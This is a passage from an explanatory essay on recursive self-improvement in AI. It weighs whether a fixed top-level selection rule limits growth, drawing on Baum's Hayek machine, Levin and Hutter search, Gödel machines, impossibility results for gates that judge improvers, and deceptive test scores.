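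The Hayek4 result is less secure than the others. Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, in *Market-Based Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Worlds*, rebuilt the system and had trouble keeping it stable. When they gave it the five rules of the published solution, it was building stacks of 30 blocks within 1,000 puzzles. When it had to find such rules itself, it typically got stuck at five blocks. Their system was not an exact copy, because they had simplified the agents and changed the rewards. The published solution also slowed down a lot when they let its agents have children, even without mutations. They attribute this to new agents always outbidding the existing ones. If so, part of the fixed framework did hold the system back, because it kept forcing new agents into a group that already worked.

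In its basic form, the machine creates new agents by random mutation and never gets better at it. Baum and Durdanovic also tried a version in which some agents specialize in writing or modifying others, and earn a share of the profits if their creations do well. After a week, this version performed 30% to 50% better than a control in which random mutants replaced whatever these creators produced. The creators had evidently learned something about making good agents, but they used so much computing time that the system did no better than the basic one.

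Baum and his co-author had some doubts about fixed rules. They wrote that choosing constants such as the profit share by hand felt like fixing prices, which tends to make real economies inefficient, and that the Hayek machine could in principle learn such constants. They would still have kept the auction, but if the constants can be learned, it is harder to say which part of the machine counts as the fixed top level.

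*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent version that uses language models. Every agent is a pair of prompts for the same frozen model, one describing when to act and the other what to do. Agents pay each other much as in the Hayek machine, although each agent's bid is fixed when it first competes. The model writes new prompts by varying those of rich agents and correcting those of bankrupt ones. On a set of mathematics problems, agents that could each write only short outputs went from 15.9% correct to 57.0% in the best run. The average across runs was 43.9%, below the 51.9% that the same model scored working alone without that restriction.

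Qi and colleagues also tested the system with parts removed on a set of financial research questions, where the full version averaged 52.5%. It averaged 48.0% without the auction, 33.5% without new versions of successful agents, and 26.0% without corrected versions of failed ones. At least on this task, most of the benefit came from producing better agents rather than from choosing among them. They name the frozen model as a key limitation, since new prompts may not be enough for tasks that need new skills. Like the Rubik's cube results, this suggests a limit in the underlying machinery, but none of these experiments compared a fixed top level with one that the system could improve.

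### Planned economies and the first choosers

Baum gave a more general reason why the top level can't be very smart, which he thought was basically Hayek's reason why nobody can run a planned economy. As Qi and colleagues summarize Hayek's argument, the knowledge an economy uses is scattered among many people, and no central authority can collect it. Prices convey enough of it for people to coordinate without anyone seeing the whole.

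Yudkowsky accepted only part of this analogy. He wrote that a top level can't be as smart as the whole system unless it *is* the whole system or the rest does no thinking. But it doesn't have to be simple. The top level of a large market economy is far more complex than any human planner, and one could just as easily say that the planners' mistake was to give the economy a top level that was too simple.

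Baum and Yudkowsky seem to have different parts of the market in mind. Baum's auctioneer corresponds to the rules of trade, which can be short and permanent. Yudkowsky's uppermost level is the pattern of prices and transactions that those rules produce, which nobody wrote down. Baum's argument only requires the rules to be simple, so this reply doesn't weaken it much, but it does show that the analogy can't prove that a simple top level is *necessary*.

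Yudkowsky also doubted that a good AI has to resemble a market. The cells in a body cooperate better than the ants in a colony, and ants cooperate better than people do, because evolution acted on them in different ways. A designer who builds all the modules from scratch could perhaps get them to cooperate in ways that human societies can't. This is a fair objection to auctions as a model for all good design, but a design without auctions could still have a fixed selection rule.

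He also distinguished simplicity from ignorance. A lookup table is simple but can contain any amount of knowledge. A programmer who invents a general sorting method is very complex, yet she may know nothing about the particular items people will sort with it. Baum's auctioneer happens to be both simple and ignorant.

Baum suspected that intelligence evolved in the order his argument suggests. Bacteria already had a unit that picked the best alternative according to simple signals of pain and reward. Evolution then improved the information that reached this unit much more than the unit itself, which would make wanting older than thinking. He allowed that the unit must have changed somewhat to use better information, but he didn't think this was the main development.

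Yudkowsky found this intriguing but wasn't sure he believed it. It would mean that humans had inherited a rule for choosing almost unchanged from before complex cells existed, as they did ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's energy carrier. He preferred the idea that the first nervous systems were complete circuits, like simple thermostats, whose parts later became more specialized. Neither he nor Baum offered direct evidence. Even if Baum is right that human intelligence evolved with a nearly constant chooser, a better one might still have made a difference.

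Yudkowsky also doubted whether a brain has only one top level. He took the term to mean a behaviour that is useful to apply to everything the other modules do, and counted at least three in the human mind: reinforcement, reflection and real-time control. Baum's chooser resembles reinforcement. Reflection, which people use to examine and correct their own thinking, is much harder to picture as a short piece of code that never changes.

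### Frozen at the top or frozen at the bottom

Yudkowsky's rule that deeper changes bring more power is compatible with a fixed top level. Baum could accept the rule and still keep his auctioneer fixed, because the machinery below it can still be improved.

They were in fact freezing different parts. Baum keeps the selection rule at the top fixed. In the weak case that Yudkowsky described to Goertzel in February 2002, the learning algorithms at the *bottom* stay fixed. A system can have either restriction without the other:

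| | Underlying machinery fixed | Underlying machinery changeable |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rule at the top fixed | The Hayek machine | Evolution; an AI that rewrites its own code under a fixed selection rule |
| Selection rule at the top changeable | Human culture | An AI that can rewrite everything, including its selection rule |

The Hayek machine has both restrictions, since its agents can change neither the auction nor the language they are written in. Human culture has the same brains to work with as before, but people have changed how they decide which ideas to keep, for example by introducing controlled experiments. (Someone who regards inborn pleasure and pain as the top level would put culture in the upper row.)

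Evolution is harder to place. The rule that selects whatever survives and reproduces never changes. But the machinery that copies and combines genes is itself a product of genes, and it has changed a great deal, for instance through sexual reproduction. Baum wrote that evolution evolves to evolve better, partly by finding meaningful chunks that it can combine in new ways. Over the few million years of human evolution that Yudkowsky had in mind, evolution was closer to the left-hand column.

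The interesting case for Baum's argument is an AI that rewrites its own code under a fixed selection rule. Suppose the parcel firm lets its program retrain the language model that writes the new modules, and the program still keeps whatever lowers the total driving hours. If a retrained model writes better modules and also finds better ways to train its successor, the gains make the improver more intelligent. The process is then strongly self-improving, even though the line of code that makes the final decision has not changed since the first night. A fixed top level therefore does not by itself make a process weakly self-improving.

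This argument holds when the top level is a goal or a selection rule. If the top level is the improvement procedure, more depends on what "fixed" means. An instruction such as "ask the best code-writing module for a new version" can stay the same while the module improves, so the procedure's proposals improve even though its code is fixed. The improver is constant, and the process weak, only if everything the procedure relies on also stays equally capable.

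Yudkowsky meant his reply that the whole agent can work on improving itself as a criticism, but it also supports Baum here. He wrote that for Good's intelligence explosion, it hardly matters which level contributes most or which level gets better. If that is right, a simple fixed top level is no obstacle to strong self-improvement. It doesn't follow that such a system could become as capable as one that also improves its top level, which neither man proved or disproved.

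### Whether the bottom has to stay fixed

In an online argument about Eurisko, computer scientist Douglas Lenat's program that searched for new rules of thumb, Russell Wallace claimed that a self-modifying system can make useful changes to its upper layers only because the layers underneath don't change. If he is right, the right-hand column of the table is empty. He regarded his claim as a general principle that applies to engineering, biology and politics. The Hayek machine is a good example of it, since thousands of agents came and went while their programming language stayed the same.

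Another participant objected that, hardware aside, software doesn't need a permanent lower layer if every component has a precise specification. The objection relied on the Curry–Howard correspondence, a result in logic by which a program can be read as a proof and its type as the statement it proves. An AI could then replace any component, however deep, with another that provably meets the same specification. Wallace thought this approach was promising and was working on it himself. One could, for example, specify what an indexing program has to do and then search for faster ones. But he pointed out that nobody can write such a specification for an intuitive user interface, because what is intuitive depends on the people who use it. The reply was that an AI could learn about people from its surroundings.

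Another suggestion in the same argument was that an AI could write a complete new version of itself, test it on a simulated computer, then shut down and start the successor. None of the old software would have to survive. Wallace replied that the most important test is whether the successor can write a good successor of its own, which can only be determined by testing the second successor in the same way, and so on without end. His critic answered that the AI could give the new version other programming tasks that are hard to solve but easy to check, and infer from the results how well it would work on itself.

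That answer seems reasonable, although success on other tasks is evidence, not a guarantee. Wallace's principle looks too strong as a claim that some layer of software has to last for ever. A more plausible, weaker version is that something has to keep working while the system changes something else. In the design based on proofs, this would be the rule that the system accepts a replacement only if its proof is valid. Applying that rule requires no information about how the new component works or where it came from, and the rule could stay the same while the system replaced all its other software. In this case, removing the fixed layer at the bottom has produced a fixed selection rule at the top, much like Baum's auctioneer.

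## What computability theory says about fixed code at the top

Computability theory is the mathematical study of what programs can and cannot do, and one of its oldest results is close to Baum's claim. In the 1930s, Alan Turing described a universal machine, a single fixed device that can do the work of any other computing machine, given a description of that machine as input. An ordinary computer is roughly such a device. Its processor has a fixed set of instructions, but it can run programs that nobody had thought of when it was built.

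Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, treats everything a self-improving agent can change, including its tests and its improver, as data for a fixed simulator. The simulator reads the current improver, carries out its next instruction and stores the result, which may be a new improver. It can repeat this through any number of rewrites. An agent that rewrites its own improver can therefore solve only problems that some program on the fixed simulator could already solve. For example, it will never be able to tell, for every possible program, whether that program eventually stops.

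Fixed code at the top therefore need not limit what a system can compute. But this result assumes unlimited time and memory, and Lu stresses that it puts no limit on practical improvement. For instance, an agent could answer more and more questions quickly by storing answers in a table, even if it could already work out each answer slowly.

The result also assumes that the right program is available. Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, distinguishes universality in computation from a hypothetical universal capacity to learn, which would let a program improve itself without limit. Chimpanzees learn, he writes, but they will never create even a chimp-level AI. A fixed interpreter could run a brilliant improver if somebody supplied the code, but it does not help find that code.

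### The emulation penalty

What fixed code usually costs is time. One way to measure this is the *emulation penalty*. It is the time a system needs to run a program by the fastest emulation it can manage, divided by the time the program would take directly on the same hardware. The largest penalty over all programs gives a rough idea of how far the system is from being able to turn itself into anything its hardware could run. The penalties in this table are guesses:

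| How the system runs new code | Penalty | Time for a one-hour job |
|---|---|---|
| It writes machine code and runs it | 1 | 1 hour |
| It writes code in a slower, high-level language | 10 to 100 | 10 hours to 4 days |
| It works through the code on paper | A billion or more | 114,000 years or more |

People are in the bottom row. With enough paper and time, a person could carry out any program by hand, so humans are universal in Turing's sense. But they can't load the program into their neurons, which is the limitation Yudkowsky had in mind when he complained about neurons that fire at 200 Hz. How serious a handicap fixed code is depends on the size of the penalty, and the theory contains examples with penalties ranging from about 2 to numbers with hundreds of digits.

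### Levin's universal search

If fixed code can run any program, it can also try all of them. Leonid Levin published a method for this in 1973. It works on problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, where one multiplication checks the answer. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, describes the procedure in roughly these steps:

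1. List all possible programs, written as strings of bits.
2. Run them all in parallel, and give a program of *l* bits a share of 2^(−l) of the computing time. A 3-bit program gets an eighth of the time and a 10-bit program about a thousandth.
3. Whenever a program produces an answer, check it.
4. Stop at the first correct answer.

Suppose some program of *l* bits, running alone, would find and check the answer in *t* steps. The search gives it one step in every 2^l, so the search finishes after at most about 2^l × *t* steps, even if nobody knows in advance which program it is.

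If the program has 20 bits and needs 1,000 steps, the factor is about a million and the search takes about a billion steps, or one second on a computer that does a billion steps per second. If the program has 100 bits, about as much as thirteen letters of ordinary text, the factor is about 10^30 and the same computer would need 40 million billion years.

Levin search is still optimal in the sense that this factor, though it may be huge, doesn't grow with the size of the problem, as Schmidhuber points out in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*. If some short program can find the prime factors of numbers in a time that rises slowly with their length, then the time for Levin search rises at the same rate, though it may be many times longer.

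*How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (Levin, 2022) describes a search that ranks each solution by the length of the program that generates it plus the logarithm of that program's running time. A 20-bit program that takes about a thousand steps ranks equally with a 10-bit program that takes about a million, and the search reaches both after about a billion steps. Levin recalls that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov was not impressed by this kind of optimality, which he found too abstract.

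Levin doubts that the constant factors have to be enormous. He argues that human brains evolved for jumping in trees and still proved Fermat's theorem, so they must contain some quite efficient and universal way of guessing. But he also notes that every wasted bit in a program doubles the search time. This may help explain why the programming language mattered so much to the Hayek machine. If a language needs 30 extra bits to express the idea that several coloured squares belong to one piece of a Rubik's cube, a Levin search for programs that use the idea will take about a billion times longer. Levin search is only a rough model of what the Hayek machine did, but the example shows that a fixed language at the bottom can slow a search far more than a fixed rule at the top.

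Hutter also discusses an even simpler schedule, from a textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi. The computer runs program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second step that remains, and so on, so program *k* gets one step in 2^k. Li and Vitányi suggested that this would do worse than a cleverer schedule as *k* increases. Hutter noticed that the cleverer schedule is itself a program on the list, so the simple schedule runs it too and is slower only by a constant factor. This is similar to Baum's claim that a better layer underneath can make up for a simple top level. But Hutter still recommends the cleverer schedule in practice, because the constant is large.

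### Hutter's algorithm

Levin search pays its factor of 2^l on every problem, however long the problem takes. It also needs a quick way to check answers. Hutter's own algorithm avoids both by searching for proofs. It starts from a slow program, or from any formal specification of what to compute, and runs three fixed processes side by side:

| Process | Share of time | Task |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | Go through all possible proofs, looking for one that some program always gives the specified result within a certain time bound |
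| B | 10% | Calculate these time bounds for the input at hand, and keep track of the program with the lowest one |
| C | 80% | Run the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, changing to a better program when B finds one |

Let *p* be any program that provably does the job, and let t_p(x) be a proven bound on its running time for the input *x*. Hutter proved that his algorithm takes at most

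5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time(t_p(x)) + c_p

steps, where time(t_p(x)) is the time needed to calculate the bound itself, and the constants d_p and c_p depend on the program but not on the input. The 5 comes from process C. Its repeated runs add up to at most four times the bound, and since it has only 80% of the computer, four becomes five.

Hutter's example is multiplying two tables of numbers, each with *n* rows and *n* columns. The standard method takes about 2n³ steps, and a faster one takes a constant multiple of n^2.81. When he wrote, nobody knew whether any method needed only a constant multiple of n² log n. If one exists and has a proof, his algorithm is already within a factor of five of it for large enough tables.

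The problem is c_p, which is 40 × 2^(L+1) times a multiple of L², where *L* is the length of the proof in bits. For a proof of 1,000 bits (125 characters), that is about 10^309 steps even if the unspecified multiple is 1. Hutter calls such bounds "tremendous". The algorithm can remember the programs it has found, so it needs to take these steps only once, but even that is infeasible. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber notes that a one-time addition to the running time is generally better than Levin's factor, though either can make universal search infeasible.

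Hutter's result also covers only programs for which the proofs exist. This restriction gets around a theorem by Manuel Blum, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless series of faster ones. Hutter adds that his own theorem doesn't help with poorly specified problems, which seem to include most of what people want from an intelligent system. For example, a firm can formally specify what it means to multiply two tables, but not to run a parcel service well.

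With these restrictions, Hutter also proved that the fastest program for a task is among the shortest. One can take the shortest program that provably does the job and wrap his fixed code around it, and the result will be slower than any longer program by at most the factor and constants above. So a short, permanent top level can be enough in principle. Peter van Emde Boas pointed out one gap to him. The formal system can't prove that Hutter's algorithm is correct, because that would also prove the system's own consistency, and Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't do that. Process A would therefore never put Hutter's algorithm on its own list.

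### A dispatcher that never changes

Almost all of that enormous constant comes from searching for a proof. By Hutter's estimate, checking a 1,000-bit proof takes only about a million steps, if the unspecified multiple is again 1. Brute-force search at the top of a system requires a lot of computation because nothing below can replace it with a better search. A top level that only allocates computing time requires much less computation.

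Suppose the parcel firm puts a short program, a dispatcher, at the top of its route planner and never changes it. Each night the dispatcher runs the original nightly loop for four hours and whatever improver is stored in a certain file for another four. At first the file holds a copy of the same loop. If the lower layers produce a better improver, it replaces the one in the file, and the dispatcher runs it from then on.

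Each improver now needs twice as many nights for its work as it would with the computer to itself. Suppose the first one needs 40 hours of computing to write a better improver, and each new improver needs half as long as the one before it:

| Improver | Hours to write its successor | Nights without the dispatcher | Nights with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
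| All, if the halving never stopped | 80 | 10 | 20 |

The slowdown stays at a factor of two however many improvers follow one another, because the dispatcher runs each of them directly. If each improver instead ran inside the previous one and got half of its time, the tenth would have about a thousandth of the night. The dispatcher also doesn't affect whether growth explodes. By Ord's theorem, that depends partly on whether the lengths of all the loops add up to a finite total, and doubling the lengths doesn't change whether they do.

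The process is strongly self-improving, and Baum's claim also holds. With the dispatcher, the system can achieve anything it could achieve without it, given twice the time.

A factor of two in time can still make a big difference to capability at any given date. In the worked model with *p* = 1, a process without a dispatcher grows from 1 to 22,026 in 100 units of time. A process with a dispatcher reaches only 148 in that time and needs another 100 units to reach 22,026. This difference could matter a great deal in a race between two systems, but it doesn't affect how far either can eventually get.

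The firm could also cut the penalty to a factor of about 1.1 by giving the current improver 90% of the night. The original loop would run in the remaining time, so it would keep going even if a useless improver got into the file, provided that the useless one couldn't interfere with it. Schmidhuber's *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* has a similar split. It spends half its search time on programs that build on its most recent success and half on fresh ones, which guarantees that old solutions never slow down a new task by much.

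Lu proved that a related design works for a small learning problem. A learner asks a teacher yes-or-no questions about numbers written with, say, twelve binary digits. The teacher has certain digit positions in mind and answers yes if an odd number of them contain a 1. The learner has to discover which positions those are. One module suggests the questions and may rewrite itself. A fixed guard gives it a limited time, and accepts its question only if the answer doesn't already follow from earlier ones. Otherwise the guard takes a question from a prepared list. The learner always finishes within twelve questions, and no learner can guarantee finishing in fewer. The fixed guard therefore doesn't increase the number of questions needed in the worst case, although it takes some computing time.

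Lu also tested whether letting the module rewrite itself helps. Halfway through the experiment, the most common kind of input changed. After the change, a module that kept revising itself had settled the answers to 49.7% of inputs on average over the course of learning, compared with 9.4% for a module that could not change. But a simple fixed strategy, which always asked the question that settled the most cases in the current sample, reached 53.2% with less computation.

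### Recognising the better improver

Lu's guard can recognise a useful question because its designers specify in advance which digits could matter. Lu also proved that no general method can extract such knowledge from arbitrary program code. The parcel firm's dispatcher needs the same kind of knowledge, since the factor of two applies only once the better improver is in the file.

If the dispatcher couldn't distinguish good improvers from bad ones, it could still share the time among all of them, as in Li and Vitányi's schedule, but the twentieth candidate would get only one step in about a million. A dispatcher that identifies the twentieth candidate as the best reduces that candidate's slowdown from a factor of about a million to a factor of two.

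Levin search can recognize a right answer with a quick check. Improvers are harder to recognize, because an improver's value depends on what it and its successors will do over a long time. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that no program can always recognize them correctly. They consider a gate, a program that examines a proposed replacement and always stops with a verdict. If someone claims that a gate approves all real improvements and nothing else, one can write a candidate that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate approves it and well if the gate rejects it, so the verdict is wrong either way.

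The problem remains even if the gate only has to find one real improvement whenever the proposals include any. It also remains if the gate can make random choices but must keep its chance of error below a third. Keeping the gate's code secret makes the candidate that defeats it harder to construct, but that candidate still exists.

This is a weak argument for a changeable top level, though. A gate that the system keeps rewriting is still, at any moment, a program that has to stop and return a verdict, and Moser and colleagues show that for a gate with a memory, some candidate defeats it in every state it can reach. A changeable gate does allow the system to correct a particular mistake after discovering it, whereas a frozen gate will repeat that mistake every time.

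These are worst-case results, and Moser and colleagues also describe a way to avoid them. If the gate scores only what a candidate does within a fixed number of steps, and considers a limited number of candidates, it can run them all and compute that limited score without error. The self-contradicting candidate is no longer a problem, because it would have to run the whole gate, which would exceed the step limit. The score may still be a poor measure of the goal, in which case the test limits the system more than the fixed code does.

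Recognizing a better improver also takes computing time, which the factor of two doesn't include. To compare two improvers fairly, the firm would have to run both on the same old modules for a while. If each trial takes a night and only one candidate in a hundred is better, the dispatcher needs about a hundred nights of trials for each improvement. The current improver could learn to reduce the number of trials by picking out promising candidates. But if it also made the final choice, the dispatcher would no longer control which improver is used.

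The other condition is that the dispatcher must let the better improver act. If the dispatcher runs it in an interpreter that makes it 100 times slower, the total slowdown is a factor of 200, because the improver also gets only half the night. If the new improver could do better by retraining the language model but has no permission to change it, its half of the night is of limited use.

How much the dispatcher supports Baum's claim depends on how much control it has. If any improver may overwrite the file without a test, the improver is effectively the top level, and the dispatcher is fixed only in the way a processor is. Baum's claim would then be true, but few people would have disputed it. If the dispatcher tests each new improver and can reject it, it is a real selection rule, much like Baum's auctioneer. In that case, a fixed top level does little to limit capability growth only as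 long as the tests are good.

### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted to avoid permanently fixed software altogether. The system that Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it has proved that the rewrite is useful. (The same condition applies to changes in its goal.)

The machine starts with two programs. One interacts with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other is a proof searcher, which uses axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's own initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a utility function that assigns a value to possible futures. The searcher tests short programs that write proofs, dividing its time among them much as Levin search does. These programs can build proofs only from the axioms and valid steps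 of logic, so they cannot produce an incorrect proof.

The searcher is looking for a proposed rewrite together with a proof that

utility of switching now > utility of continuing to search.

When the proof searcher finds such a proof, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher. The machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly. If a rewrite would make part of the proof searcher twice as fast and takes almost no time to install, it may be easy to prove the rewrite worthwhile without knowing the machine's total future utility.

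Schmidhuber's *global optimality theorem* is that, if the axioms are true, switching to the first rewrite that passes this test is better than waiting for anything else the searcher would produce. This holds because the right-hand side of the inequality already includes all the rewrites the searcher would find later. Suppose switching now is worth 100 points, while waiting a week would lead to a rewrite worth 120 even after subtracting the points lost to the delay. The inequality is then false, so the machine can't prove it from true axioms and doesn't switch. The same reasoning covers later rewrites of the rewritten machine, because their effects are also part of the utility.

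"Globally optimal" is a weaker claim here than it sounds, because it compares a rewrite only with what the existing searcher would go on to do. If the searcher would otherwise find nothing useful in the machine's lifetime, a very modest rewrite can be optimal. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever find a rewrite.

Schmidhuber's main argument for letting the machine change its top level is that a fixed search procedure can never remove its constant slowdown, which he puts at typically far more than 10^1000 for Levin's and Hutter's methods. A Gödel machine could prove that another way of searching is faster and adopt it. But it has to find its first useful proof with its original searcher, which has a constant slowdown of the same kind. If the shortest program that writes the proof has 100 bits, the slowdown is about 10^30. The machine avoids this slowdown only if some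 early rewrite has a proof that is very easy to find.

By rewriting its top level, a system can save at most the overhead that level adds. For brute-force proof search the possible gain is astronomical, but for the firm's dispatcher it is at most a factor of two. A system could also keep only its proof *checker* fixed and let a dispatcher run whatever proof searcher the lower layers have produced. It could then speed up its search much as a Gödel machine does. The case for a rewritable top level is therefore strong against the fixed searches of Levin and Hutter, but rather weak against a fixed rule as simple as Baum's.

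### Starting axioms and practical obstacles

A Gödel machine has no permanently fixed code, but it has to prove from its initial axioms that its first rewrite is useful. It can add observations to these axioms or replace them with theorems that follow from them. Still, if the initial axioms describe the environment wrongly, the machine can prove that a harmful rewrite is useful. It also has to pass over good rewrites when the axioms are too weak to prove them useful. By Gödel's results, for any consistent system of this kind there are true statements it can't prove, and some of these may be about useful rewrites.

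Moser and colleagues make this more precise for gates that accept a replacement only with a proof. In their setting, such a gate never accepts a bad replacement if its proof system is sound, but it misses infinitely many real improvements. Proving that a new program is better sometimes requires proving that the old one would run forever without giving the right answer, and no fixed set of axioms can prove this in every case where it is true.

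Schmidhuber isn't worried by this. He argues that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". That seems to overlook how often people adopt a new method because it worked better in trials, long before anyone can prove anything about it. This leads them to make mistakes that a Gödel machine with true axioms would avoid, but also to find improvements that it would have to ignore.

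Replacing the proof searcher raises a further problem. The new searcher will act on whatever it proves, so the obvious way to justify it is to show that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't show that in general about itself, so it can't show it about an equally strong successor either. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, and Moser and colleagues cite work on when an agent can trust its successors without becoming inconsistent or too cautious. A simple speed-up may avoid the obstacle, because the new searcher would find the same proofs, only sooner.

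The practical difficulties are at least as serious. Schmidhuber ended his paper with the open question of which theorems to give the machine at the start so that it doesn't have to prove them from scratch. Ten years later, in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's interview *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), Steunebrink described building an actual Gödel machine as ongoing work. Yampolskiy counts the design among the methods based on Levin search, an approach he considers infeasible in practice.

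Better theorem provers would help find proofs, but somebody still has to turn the question into mathematics. For the parcel firm, the axioms would have to cover traffic, weather, customers and the code of a language model with billions of parameters before the program could prove that a new module will save an hour next Tuesday. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, note that such proofs are hard to get for learning systems evaluated on noisy data. Their alternative accepts a change if statistical tests support it, and keeps the chance of *ever* accepting a change that isn't an improvement below a limit the user chooses. This guarantee holds only if the tests are valid, and only for the specified evaluation objective. A stricter limit makes the system miss more real improvements or need more testing. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further and replaces the proof with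 a benchmark, as *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) notes.

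## How a fixed test can limit growth

The parcel firm's dispatcher adds little delay if it can identify a better improver, but in practice it has to rely on a test. This is a bigger problem for Baum's simple top level than speed was, because a rule that selects by test score has no basis for keeping an improvement that doesn't affect the score.

### Scores that run out

Suppose the shortest possible plans for the firm's 200 stored delivery days add up to 9,000 driving hours, and after some months the planner reaches that total. No later version can beat it. If it never snowed on those days, a version with a new module that handles snow well will also total 9,000, and the program will discard it because the rule requires a lower total. The score is saturated, meaning that further improvements to the planner no longer affect it.

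Mahoney gave a similar example in 2008. An agent makes a randomly modified copy of itself, the two play chess, and the loser dies. After many rounds the survivors should play very well. But if they ever solve chess, no game can reveal a further improvement.

A test can stop being useful long before a system reaches the top score, because small gains are hard to detect. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety* (Turchin, 2018) reports a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a 1% improvement takes more than 10,000 games, or about a day on a home computer. Turchin's example is a result of 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even that is weak evidence, because if there are no draws, a program no better than the old one would do at least as well about one time in six. Halving the gain quadruples the number of games needed, so a system near the top score could spend most of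 its time on testing.

### Scores that mislead the search

A score can also stop progress when much better scores are still possible. Suppose a new module groups the firm's parcels by district. This would save many hours if the program also rewrote the module that orders the stops, but on its own it adds forty hours. The nightly rule rejects it, so the planner never reaches the better combination. Researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection call such a score deceptive.

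In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley tested this with simulated robots in mazes. A small neural network controlled each robot. The same evolutionary algorithm bred the networks in every condition, and only the reward differed. Some runs rewarded robots for finishing close to the exit. Others rewarded novelty, meaning finishing far from where other robots had finished, whether or not that was near the exit. A third group assigned rewards at random.

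| Maze | Runs solved, closeness | Runs solved, novelty | Runs solved, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, rewarding novelty took about 18,000 trials on average to produce a robot that reached the exit, while rewarding closeness to the exit took about 56,000. In the hard maze, dead ends lead towards the exit, and a successful robot has to go through places that score much worse. Rewarding closeness worked no better there than rewarding robots at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) found the same weakness in other mazes. In the most deceptive one, rewarding closeness failed in all 100 runs.

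Novelty search has limits too. Robots could earn rewards by wandering to new places outside the maze once its outer walls were gone. The difference between 5 and 2 successes is also not statistically significant. Lehman and Stanley designed their mazes to be deceptive, and they warn against concluding that novelty search is "better" in general. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) reports solving deceptive problems another way, by splitting the objective into parts and selecting on those, without any explicit reward for diversity.

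Novelty search also has a fixed top level. Its designers chose the measure of novelty by hand, and that measure stayed the same throughout each run. The experiment therefore compares two fixed scores, one of which worked almost every time.

Further runs in the hard maze suggest why. When Lehman and Stanley divided the maze into a grid of only 16 squares and treated all finishing points within a square as the same, novelty search still solved it, though it took about three times as long. When they treated all points at the same distance from the exit as the same, novelty search succeeded in only 11 of 40 runs. A crude score can be enough if it separates useful intermediate steps from dead ends. Even a very precise measure of distance from the exit can give the same score to a robot on the right path and one stuck behind a wall.

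### Judging a more capable child

A system that tests its own successors may also be limited by its own intelligence. Mahoney argued that no agent could reliably create or test a successor smarter than itself, because doing so would take the successor's level of intelligence. He pointed out that nobody knows how to test for an IQ above 200. He wanted a model of self-improvement in which the parent alone decides which of its successors are fit.

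He also argued that a program can't output another of greater algorithmic complexity. A program's algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. In Mahoney's thread, Peter de Blanc gave the counterexample of a program that copies itself and adds one to a model number in each copy. The series of copies never ends, but only finitely many programs are as simple as the first, so one of them must output a program more complex than itself. Thomas McCabe replied that this was correct but irrelevant. The complexity of an output can't exceed that of the program and its input by more than a small constant, but by this measure a billion PCs are hardly more complex than one, and they are far more useful. Any real machine also receives much complex input from the world.

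The argument about testing is harder to dismiss. Mahoney himself considered getting around it by using problems that suit Levin search, such as factoring large numbers. A parent could easily check a child's answer, however the child found it. Unlike chess, this test can also keep getting harder, because there are always larger numbers to factor.

He still wasn't satisfied, because no one has proved that factoring is hard. People believe it is hard because many have tried and failed, so solving such a problem shows only that an agent is slightly more intelligent than the group that failed. A type of problem that is hard in general can also have easy instances. He concluded that choosing a set of hard problems takes as much intelligence as solving them.

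That conclusion seems too strong. Anyone with a computer can multiply two random 1,000-digit primes and pose the product as a factoring problem without knowing how to factor such numbers. A set of problems can also show whether a parent or its child is better if one solves more of them than the other, even if the problems aren't provably hard. Likewise, a scorekeeper who knows only what checkmate is can find out which of two grandmasters is stronger by counting wins.

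Mahoney's argument is stronger where results are slow or unclear. A parent can count the numbers a child factors, but it has to judge the child's thirty-year plan by its reasoning, which the parent may be unable to follow. Turchin lists art, philosophy and predictions about the remote future as fields where success is poorly defined or can't be measured soon.

Mahoney's other worry was that most random changes make a child worse, and a weak test may not filter them out. Repeating the test helps if the errors are independent. If one trial picks the better agent 60% of the time, the majority of 101 trials will pick it about 98% of the time. But if the parent has a blind spot that makes it misjudge a certain kind of child, all 101 trials may give the same wrong answer.

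### Grading its own work

Many current systems generate answers, grade them, and train on the ones that pass. This can work only if the system is better at grading than at generating. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions correctly. If it approves 80% of its right answers and 10% of its wrong ones, two thirds of the approved answers are right. If it instead approves 40% of the wrong ones, only a third are right. If it approves wrong answers as often as right ones, the share of approved answers that are right stays at 20%, however many answers the model produces.

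Chen and colleagues rank grading signals by reliability in their July 2026 survey:

| Signal | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifiers | Proof checkers, type systems | Few tasks have one |
| Execution feedback | Tests, compilers, benchmarks | Passing doesn't prove that the program is correct |
| Learned judges | Reward models, language models as graders | Limited by the judge's own ability |
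| Self-assessment | A model's confidence, or agreement among its answers | The easiest to game |

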